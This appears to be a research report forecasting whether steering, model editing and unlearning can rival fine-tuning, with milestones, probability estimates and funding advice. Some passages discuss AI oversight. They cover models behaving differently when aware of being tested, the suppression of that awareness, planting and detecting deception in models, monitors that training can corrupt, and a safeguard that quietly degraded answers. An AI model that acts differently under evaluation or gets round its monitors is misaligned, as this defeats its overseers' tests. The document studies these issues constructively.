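**Milestone 1.** An independent group steers a model with more than 100 billion parameters and comes within 2 percentage points of both tuned LoRA and well-written prompts. The targets include broad traits and exact requests, such as a required word. The group takes the steering directions from labelled activations or from units chosen for their function, and fits only the steering strength to the model's outputs.

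Nobody has reported such a test. The largest model in the AxBench comparisons had 32 billion parameters, and it was not compared with a LoRA baseline. Steering without gradient descent still fails on exact wording. *From Weights to Activations* (2026), a review of ways to adapt models, notes that researchers mostly compare steering methods with each other or with prompting, and seldom with fine-tuning.

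*Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* compares steering with LoRA and ReFT on 11 tasks, which is close to the right test of competitiveness. But the steering methods use one set of examples to find a direction and another to tune its strength, while LoRA and ReFT get only the second set. LoRA also changes only MLP output weights, whereas steering acts after every layer. A fairer test would give every method the same examples and the same amount of tuning. Adila and colleagues equalized the tuning by trying five learning rates for each method, but only on models of 1 and 4 billion parameters.

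The test also needs enough questions. The 11-task comparison used 50 test prompts per task. If two methods each succeed about half the time, the 95% margin of error on the difference between them is

1.96 × √(2 × 0.25 / 50) ≈ 0.20

or 20 percentage points. Reducing the margin to 2 points takes about 4,800 prompts. A university group with enough hardware could run this on an open model, as could a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute.

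### Losses over long tasks

**Milestone 2.** On agent tasks of several hundred steps or more, a steered model completes as many tasks as a model fine-tuned for the same behaviour, and does no worse on safety tests.

Small differences in error rates, which a benchmark of single replies would miss, add up in long tasks. Suppose that at each step, a fine-tuned model has a 0.05% chance of making a mistake that causes the task to fail, and a steered model has a 0.1% chance. Over 10 steps, both succeed at least 99% of the time. Over 1,000 steps, the fine-tuned model succeeds 61% of the time and the steered model 37%.

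Agents also meet inputs unlike the ones their developers tested. Yang and colleagues compared 13 methods on Gemma 2 2B, first with English questions and then with questions in four other languages. With most methods, the model still expressed the concept about as strongly after the switch, but the loss of relevance grew with 11 methods and the loss of fluency with 9. The loss of relevance rose from 0.27 to 0.61 points out of 2 with difference of means, and from 0.30 to 0.47 with LoRA.

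There has been some progress on both parts of the problem. *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026) steers agents of 4 to 8 billion parameters through household tasks. One kind of steering vector encouraged early planning, which shortened the route in a task that took the unsteered agent 33 steps. Another kind broke repetitive loops and kept the agent from stopping too soon. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours changes the others in three models. The similarity between two steering directions explained at most 23% of these effects, but a forecasting method could rank the likely side effects and predict whether each behaviour would become stronger or weaker. If the forecasting method also works over hundreds of steps, developers will have to test far fewer combinations.

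Makers of agent benchmarks could report this milestone for open models, and laboratories could report it for their own.

### Thousands of edits

**Milestone 3.** A model with at least 70 billion parameters receives 10,000 corrections, one batch at a time, through edits at places chosen by analysing its internals. Afterwards, it has lost no more of its earlier corrections or general ability than a fine-tuned model. Testers score its full written answers.

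Fine-tuning has set a high standard. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, used it to put 100,000 facts into Qwen 2.5 72B. The model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time but answered 57.6% of rephrased questions correctly. Its average score on general tests fell from 64.8% to 62.5%.

Editing papers disagree about which methods keep working after many edits. *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres* (2025) stopped at 5,000 edits on Qwen 2.5 7B because more caused severe collapse. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) reports that a method called UltraEdit was still usable after 500,000 successive edits on models of 6 to 8 billion parameters, while scores for fine-tuning, MEMIT and AlphaEdit often collapsed to near zero. But in tests by Yang, Tang and colleagues, UltraEdit declined after about 20,000 edits and fine-tuning held up. These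 tests used different datasets and ran fine-tuning differently. A result would be more convincing if supporters of editing and of fine-tuning agreed on the test procedure beforehand.

Some of the more durable editing methods don't locate facts in the model. RLEdit, for example, trains a second network to produce the weight changes. Where the edit is made also seems to matter little for teaching the model a fact. Yang, Tang and colleagues tried 160 places in Llama 3 8B, and the model could learn the new facts almost perfectly with edits at nearly all of them. The choice of place mattered more for answering rephrased questions and keeping general ability, so analysing the internals would have to help with those.

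### Removal that lasts

**Milestone 4.** Knowledge removed from a finished model is as hard to relearn as knowledge filtered out of the training data, and removing it costs less than training a model on filtered data.

Unlearning is still far from this. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), a model unlearned with RMU recovered the missing knowledge after training on 13 million tokens of the relevant text, while a model trained on strictly filtered data needed 92 million. The gap may widen with model size. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that as models grew, RMU's resistance to relearning weakened faster than that of filtering. At 1.8 billion parameters, the RMU model needed one-thirteenth as many tokens to relearn as a model trained on data with individual dangerous tokens removed.

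Researchers can also make unlearning look more durable by removing less. Suppose one method lowers accuracy to 30% and relearning brings it back to 50%, while another lowers it to 45% and relearning brings it to 60%. Accuracy rebounds less with the second method, but an attacker ends up with more knowledge. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing versions that have forgotten the same amount. The paper's addition to an existing method targets less prominent directions in the model's activations, and it consistently lowered accuracy after relearning. Passing the milestone would also require a filtered model for comparison, which mainly laboratories and a few research institutes can afford to train.

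### Released models and paying customers

**Milestone 5.** A system card describes a specific intervention on the internals of a released model, including what it improves and how it compares with a training-based alternative. The intervention stays in use for at least six months.

Anthropic may already have met a looser version of this milestone. On 9 June 2026, it released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that would quietly weaken the model's answers to requests about building frontier AI models. Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic. The original system card, preserved by Willison (2026), said the safeguard would use methods such as "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT)". The "or" leaves it unclear whether the safeguard used steering vectors.

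Researchers and developers objected, and Anthropic apologised and replaced the safeguard within days. Flagged requests now go visibly to a less capable model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the first version only as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities", and says early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures. In a statement that Willison quotes, Anthropic explained that it could target invisible safeguards more narrowly and release them quickly with very few false positives. Speed and narrow targeting are advantages, but the safeguard was meant to make the model worse at something, which is much easier than making it better.

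**Milestone 6.** On a platform that sells both training and internals-based control, customers use internals-based control for at least a tenth of jobs that customise a model's behaviour, and keep doing so for a year.

No provider seems to have published such a figure. A provider would have to report it, preferably along with customers' own trials. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that critics were angry that a user could get a deliberately weakened answer without knowing it. This suggests that customers might accept steering that they switch on themselves, provided they can see what it does.

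### How the three groups would bet

The table gives each group's likely bet on whether the milestone will be met by the end of 2029.

| Milestone | Training keeps its lead | Internals catch up | The two merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Large-model test | No | Yes | No, though learned vectors would pass |
| 2. Long agent tasks | No | Yes | No, but internals help train better agents |
| 3. Successive edits | No | Yes | No |
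| 4. Lasting removal | No | Yes | No, developers confine knowledge during training |
| 5. Released model | Perhaps, for a narrow safeguard | Yes | Perhaps, though most uses are in testing and training |
| 6. Customers' choice | No | Yes | No, customers buy fine-tuning guided by internals |

Meeting both milestones 1 and 2 would be the strongest evidence, because together they cover effectiveness and side effects in models of the size people use. Milestone 6 would also be strong evidence, since customers bear the full consequences of a bad choice, but discounts or marketing could distort it. Milestone 4 would show competitiveness in one valuable niche, and milestone 3 in a smaller one. Milestone 5 is weak evidence because a single laboratory could meet it with one narrow intervention.

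A relabelled form of training could meet milestone 1 if there were no condition on where the directions come from. Heyman and Vandeputte describe their method as an interpretable steering module, but they use gradient descent to fit it to the effect of a prompt. Xu and colleagues developed a training objective that improved results whether they applied it to weights, LoRA or steering vectors. If a steering vector wins because of a better objective, we should credit the objective. Milestones 3 and 4 carry the same risk, since many editing and unlearning methods are mostly gradient descent.

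Testers can use a control to check whether identifying a part of the model helped the winning method. The control uses the same data and the same number of adjustable values, but replaces the identified part with one that is random or chosen by training. If the control does as well, identifying the part contributed nothing.

### How a milestone can be passed without progress

Research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) shows that a field can come to rely on unreliable tests. Developers of new SAEs usually compare them on SAEBench, a standard set of tests. Chanin (2026) audited six of these tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and advises against using two.

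Both of the rejected tests involve control. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that has learned a false shortcut, such as that doctors are men. The tester deletes the SAE features most related to gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. Targeted probe perturbation deletes the features most important for recognising one category, such as a profession, and checks that the other categories can still be identified from the model's activations.

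Chanin trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and tested them at many points during training. When the tests deleted 500 features, scores on both tests fell as training went on, which would mean an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. Chanin also used artificial data with 16,384 known features, so the right answer was available. At its standard setting, the test for spurious correlations ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of 35 trained ones. With 500 deletions, better SAEs tended to score worse.

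Random variation can produce a winner too. Chanin ran the same tests five times on one unchanged SAE. With 50 deletions, the score for targeted probe perturbation averaged 0.094 and had a standard deviation of 0.021. To be 95% confident that two SAEs differ after testing each once, a researcher would need a gap of

2.776 × √2 × 0.021 ≈ 0.08

which is nearly as large as the average score itself. If the noise follows a bell curve, running the test four times and publishing the best result would raise the score to about 0.116 on average. That looks like a 23% improvement, and the SAE hasn't changed.

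Chanin also trained four similar kinds of SAE from three random starting points each. On nine of the measures, a different kind scored best for each starting point. Even the most reliable test, which uses 113 datasets compared with 5 in the version it is based on, did poorly at telling similar SAEs apart. Chanin also cites research in which SAEs with random features matched trained ones on several standard tests.

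A milestone such as "SAE control improves by 20% on SAEBench" could therefore be met by luck, or by an SAE that had got worse. The six milestones are less vulnerable to this problem because they measure what a developer wants from the model. They still need several runs, a random control and a scoring rule fixed in advance. Testers should also try the scoring rule on a case with a known answer, as Chanin did with the perfect SAE.

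### One result, worked through

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that interpretability-based control will ever match fine-tuning generally, and then Milestone 1 is met. The forecaster had given the milestone a 60% chance of being met by 2029 if control will eventually match fine-tuning, and a 15% chance if it won't. The 60% is below 100% because progress might come later, or nobody might run the test. The 15% is above zero because the LoRA baseline might be badly tuned, or the result might hold for only one model.

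Out of 100 such situations, catch-up is coming in 20, and the milestone is met in 12 of them. Catch-up is not coming in the other 80, and the milestone is met in 12 of those as well. So the chance of catch-up, given the result, is

(0.20 × 0.60) / (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.15) = 0.12 / 0.24 = 50%

If the deadline passes without the result, the same reasoning lowers the 20% to about 11%.

A weaker version of the milestone that allowed learned vectors would change the forecast less. Such a result might be 90% likely if control through internals will catch up with training and 60% likely if it won't, so it would raise the forecast only from 20% to 27%. Two independent results that met the original milestone would raise the forecast from 20% to 80%. A second success with the same method on the same model should add much less, because it is not independent of the first.

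### Probabilities for 2027 and 2029

The probabilities below are this report's own judgement. They count only interventions that rest on something identified in the model.

| Outcome | By the end of 2027 | By the end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Wins a niche | 55% | 80% |
| Matches fine-tuning generally | 2% | 8% |
| Replaces fine-tuning | Under 1% | 2% |

**Winning a niche** means that at least two developers regularly use such an intervention for one kind of task, and a published comparison shows that it works better for that task than prompting and fine-tuning. Suppressing evaluation awareness during safety tests is still the best candidate. Lindsey's account of Anthropic's priorities suggests more such uses will follow. The main doubt about 2027 is whether anyone will publish the comparison in time.

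**Matching fine-tuning generally** means meeting milestones 1 and 2 and matching fine-tuning on a skill that laboratories now train for, such as programming. The figures in the worked example imply a 24% chance of meeting milestone 1 by the end of 2029, and the other two conditions look harder. Most of steering's recent gains came from gradient descent, and AI agents that speed up interpretability will also speed up training research. The chance is still not negligible, given Shone and Dunlap's results from steering with single neurons. If those results hold on much larger models and on exact requests, the 8% estimate will be too low.

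**Replacing fine-tuning** means several leading laboratories stop using it for most of the behaviour they now shape with it. Even if controlling models through their internals performed equally well, laboratories would have little reason to abandon data and tools that already work, and they would still need fine-tuning to teach models new skills.

If learned steering vectors and ReFT counted as control through internals, the chance that such control matches fine-tuning generally would rise to about 15% by the end of 2027 and 35% by the end of 2029.

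## What laboratories and funders should do

Laboratories and funders can reasonably pay for interpretability-based control even if they give it only an 8% chance of matching fine-tuning generally by the end of 2029. Their decision should rest on how much good the next dollar would do, which depends on the forecast, on how much others already spend, and on whether the method covers cases where training fails.

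### Who pays now

Laboratories probably spend the most on interpretability, but they don't publish the amounts, so staff numbers are the best guide. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates that more than 500 people work full-time on "iterative alignment", which means adjusting models by optimising their outputs. Most of the industry funds this work. The review's page on *Pragmatic interpretability* estimates that 30 to 60 people work on that approach, which includes probes and audits as well as steering. The review's table of research agendas gives 10 to 50 for unlearning. These figures are rough, and many of the 500 work on making products more useful. Still, a few people can achieve a lot with internals. Lindsey's team at Anthropic found the evaluation-awareness vector in 2025, and according to Nanda and colleagues, the team had five members late that year.

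Investors have put more money into one company, Goodfire, than any public programme has put into the field. Goodfire raised $50 million in April 2025 from investors including Anthropic (*Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*), and another $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion (*Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*).

Among philanthropic funders, Schmidt Sciences asks most directly whether control through internals can outperform training. Its 2026 pilot offers $300,000 to $1 million per project for detecting and reducing deception in language models. Schmidt Sciences wants steering methods that outperform prompting and fine-tuning, but it also invites negative results that show where fine-tuning consistently works better. Research on new sparse autoencoder designs qualifies only if it measures their effect on monitoring or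 steering. A much larger investment may follow if the pilot goes well.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, runs a broader call for AI safety research that includes a group of topics on model transparency. Granted AI, a grants website, summarises these topics as activation monitoring, feature discovery and applications of interpretability. Control could qualify as an application, but the summary doesn't include it.

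The UK AI Security Institute runs the largest government programme with published figures. In *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, it announced £27 million for alignment research of all kinds, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. It had received more than 800 applications. The UK government said in February 2026 that a second round would follow, but the institute now says on its page for applicants, *The Alignment Project*, that a similar programme is unlikely this year. The White House called for comparable funding in July 2025, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, but US agencies do not seem to have published a total for interpretability.

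AI companies' grants to outsiders have mostly funded work other than controlling models through their internals. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes more than $5 million in grants for biosecurity, cybersecurity and evaluating agents. Thinking Machines Lab offers researchers up to $50,000 in credits for its training service (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026).

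None of these funders gives a separate figure for control. Steering is one of three areas in the Schmidt pilot. The Alignment Project lists interventions on internals as one of four interpretability topics, alongside lie detection, methods for future models and finding situations where a model would misbehave. It notes that no such intervention has yet become "a reliable, central technique". Most of what funders call interpretability funding therefore seems to pay for monitoring and basic science.

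### What the next dollar buys

Coefficient Giving's technical safety team writes up possible grants by importance, neglectedness and tractability, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. A simple model combines the three:

value of the next $1 million = weight / total spending in $ millions

The weight combines how much good the research would do with how likely it is to succeed. Dividing by total spending accounts for neglectedness, because people usually fund the best projects first.

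Suppose that the world spends $40 million a year on training-based alignment and $4 million on steering meant to match fine-tuning. These figures and the weights below are invented. Training has a weight of 100. Steering has a weight of 200 if it will catch up and zero if it won't, so at an 8% chance its weight is 16. If the value of the next million is the weight divided by current spending in millions, it is worth 16/4 = 4 units in steering and 100/40 = 2.5 units in training. The next million should therefore go to steering, even though steering probably won't catch up.

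Steering's advantage shrinks as it receives more money. A funder with $10 million should give steering an amount s, in millions, that makes the two values equal:

16 / (4 + s) = 100 / (50 − s)

The answer is about 3.4. Other forecasts lead to very different splits.

| Chance that steering catches up | Money for steering | Money for training |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $0 | $10 million |
| 8% | $3.4 million | $6.6 million |
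| 20% | $10 million | $0 |

A funder would give steering nothing if its chance of success were below 4% and the whole budget if it were above 17.5%. How much others have already spent matters just as much. If others had already spent $8 million on steering, a funder who puts its chance of success at 8% would give it nothing. Investors' interest in Goodfire could therefore weaken the case for grants even while it makes success more likely.

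The forecast matters much less for work on cases that training handles badly. Suppose a $1 million project to better suppress evaluation awareness in safety tests has a 30% chance of working, and success is worth 20 units. Its expected value is 6 units, while the last million the funder spends buys less than 3 in every row of the table. The project's value depends little on the forecast, because testers will want to examine the exact weights that customers get, whichever family of methods shaped them. All three forecasters should therefore fund it, and they would learn more by debating its chance of success than the future of fine-tuning.

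A grant can still be wasted if someone else would have paid for the project. If a laboratory has an 80% chance of doing the project anyway, the grant adds only 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 units, which is less than the money would buy in any row of the table. This is the main reason laboratories and funders shouldn't follow the same list of priorities.

### When to pay for a test first

A funder can also pay to improve the forecast. Suppose it could first fund a trial comparing steering with tuned LoRA on one large open model. A good result is 60% likely if steering will catch up and 15% likely if it won't, the same figures as in the earlier example about Milestone 1.

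Starting from 8%, a good result raises the chance of catching up to 26%, and the whole $10 million should go to steering. A bad result lowers the chance to just under 4%, and the whole sum should go to training. In the simple model, raising an area's spending from a to b is worth its weight times ln(b/a). The average value with the trial is therefore

0.186 × [0.258 × 200 × ln(14/4)] + 0.814 × [100 × ln(50/40)] ≈ 30.2

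where 0.186 is the chance of a good result. Without the trial, the best split is worth 25.1 units. The difference of about 5 units is roughly what $2 million of training research would add, so the trial is worth buying if it costs less than that.

It should cost less. Generating 4,800 answers of 200 tokens with a model of 100 billion parameters takes about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, or around $5 of computing time for each method and setting, even if generation uses the chips inefficiently. Most of the money would go to staff. Three engineers at $100 an hour cost about $600,000 a year.

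But the trial has no value to a funder whose decision it can't change. A funder who puts the chance at 1% would raise it only to 3.9% after a good result and still give steering nothing, while one who starts at 50% would lower it to 32% after a bad result and still give steering all the money. People who are nearly certain either way have little reason of their own to pay for shared tests, so the money will have to come from those who are unsure or from funders who want to settle the disagreement for everyone. The same logic applies to the Schmidt pilot, which makes modest grants before committing a larger sum.

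### Deep understanding, practical tasks or better training

The simple model needs a weight for each kind of research, and people disagree most about the weight of basic science. Richard Ngo objected to DeepMind's change of direction because he thinks judging research by its expected impact steers people away from important discoveries. He argues that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had worked out the theories, and that requiring plans to have an impact within ten years would have made the prediction even harder. Ngo considers pragmatic interpretability more principled than much other safety work, but fears that many researchers no longer try to solve the whole problem of misalignment.

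This is a strong argument for funding some work whose use nobody can state. It helps less in choosing which work to fund, because Newton and Darwin are famous for having succeeded, and a funder has to choose before anyone knows who will succeed. Critics of Ngo's view also argue that most progress comes in small steps, and that open-ended curiosity helped create powerful AI. Ngo answers the second point by arguing that early AI researchers were trying to understand thinking, and that deep learning took over when the field set this aside to pursue measurable scores. If that history is right, using benchmarks to guide interpretability research could similarly lead the field to pursue scores instead of understanding.

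The best argument for practical tasks is that researchers find out sooner when they are wrong, as DeepMind's team did with SAEs. The risk is that researchers drop a promising method because a mature one outperforms it before it has had time to develop. Nanda and colleagues reply that a team should consciously decide what to do next when it reaches their two-week limit. It can continue if it sees progress, or try another approach to the same hard problem. Some research, such as work on new architectures, needs longer.

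They also distinguish projects that offer a method from projects that offer understanding. Researchers should compare a new method with simpler ones on the same task. Those who claim to understand something should make a prediction that isn't obvious and test it. Funders could write this distinction into their grant conditions. A team studying how models store concepts would not have to build a better steering vector, but it would have to say what results its theory rules out. This would protect much of what Ngo values and still let funders notice when a project fails.

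Other people would move the money to training. Their best argument is that developers change the models people use by training them, so an improvement can reach users with the next release. Most of steering's recent gains also came from gradient descent. More than 500 people already work on training, and the industry has commercial reasons to pay them, which weakens the case for moving the money. However, a company that pays for better programming skills doesn't necessarily pay for research on keeping virology knowledge in a removable module. Parts of training-based safety may be as neglected as steering, so funders should compare individual projects and not assume that all training research already has enough people.

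Public and philanthropic funders should spend most of their money for control on practical tasks, because researchers can already test whether control is useful. They should protect a share for basic science and judge that work by its predictions. They should also fund training research where safety and profit diverge.

### What laboratories can do

Laboratories have the large models, the training data and staff who know how to tune a baseline. They can do several useful things before it is clear which forecast is right.

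Laboratories can compare steering with fine-tuning on their own large models and publish the results even when steering does worse. Outsiders can't do this for models with unpublished architectures. A short appendix to a system card comparing the chosen steering vector with a tuned LoRA, a prompt and a random vector would help more than another demonstration on a 2-billion-parameter model.

Laboratories can also measure how evaluation awareness affects their safety tests by suppressing it and rerunning the tests, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's team has recently invested heavily in investigating unwanted behaviour, so it already has the people and tools for this work.

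Outside access to internals is harder to arrange but valuable under every forecast. A laboratory could provide it without handing over its weights. A researcher would submit labelled texts, a layer and a range of strengths, and the laboratory would compute the steering vector, run the tests and return the answers and scores. The laboratory would need to screen the answers first, because even steering in a random direction can weaken safeguards. It should also agree in advance to let the researcher publish unfavourable results, or the published evidence will remain selective.

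Laboratories should also reserve some internal monitors for audits and not train against them. This takes little effort, and a developer who has trained against every available monitor can't easily get an independent one afterward.

Laboratories have no good reason yet to move large numbers of people from post-training to steering. Training still teaches models skills that steering can't, and a small team is enough to test hybrids of the two that might improve training.

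### What funders can do

Independent tests are the clearest gap for funders to fill, because the companies best placed to run them also sell products. Schmidt Sciences plans a contest in which one group of teams creates deceptive models and another tries to detect the deception without knowing what to look for. A similar contest could test control by asking two teams to remove a planted fault and giving only one of them access to the model's internals. Judges would then look for the fault in situations neither team had seen.

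Funders can also require good baselines. A LoRA for a small model costs a few cents to train, so grantees save almost nothing by comparing a new steering method only with other steering methods. The grant should pay someone to tune the baseline, preferably someone who wants it to perform well.

Some neglected work avoids steering's side effects. The Alignment Project suggests rewriting a safety test so that it activates a model's representation of being tested as little as possible. The tester would use the model's internals to find a more convincing test, then run the unaltered model on it. If this works, testers would not need a steering vector, which might itself cause bad behaviour. Researchers outside the laboratories can also develop the method on open models.

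Money seems to limit the field, at least in Britain. The UK AI Security Institute asked for full proposals from 101 applicants and funded 60. The average grant was about £450,000, so funding the other 41 would have cost about £18 million. Reviewers had reasons for turning them down, but a new funder could start by finding out which of those proposals narrowly missed.

Other decisions should wait for evidence, whoever makes them.

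| Decision | Evidence to wait for |
|---|---|
| Replacing a step of post-training with steering | Milestones 1 and 2, on large models and long tasks |
| Keeping a released model's facts up to date by editing located weights | Milestone 3, on thousands of successive edits |
| Publishing a model's weights after unlearning, without having filtered its training data | Milestone 4, on removal that lasts |
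| Paying to build large steering services for customers | Milestone 5, with a published comparison |
| Rewarding models in training for harmless internal readings | Tests in which held-out monitors still detect the behaviour afterwards |

A company that plans to publish a model's weights should demand much stronger evidence before relying on unlearning to remove dangerous knowledge than it would before adopting steering. If unlearning fails, the company can't recall the published copies, whereas a company that adopts steering too early can switch it off and go back to fine-tuning.
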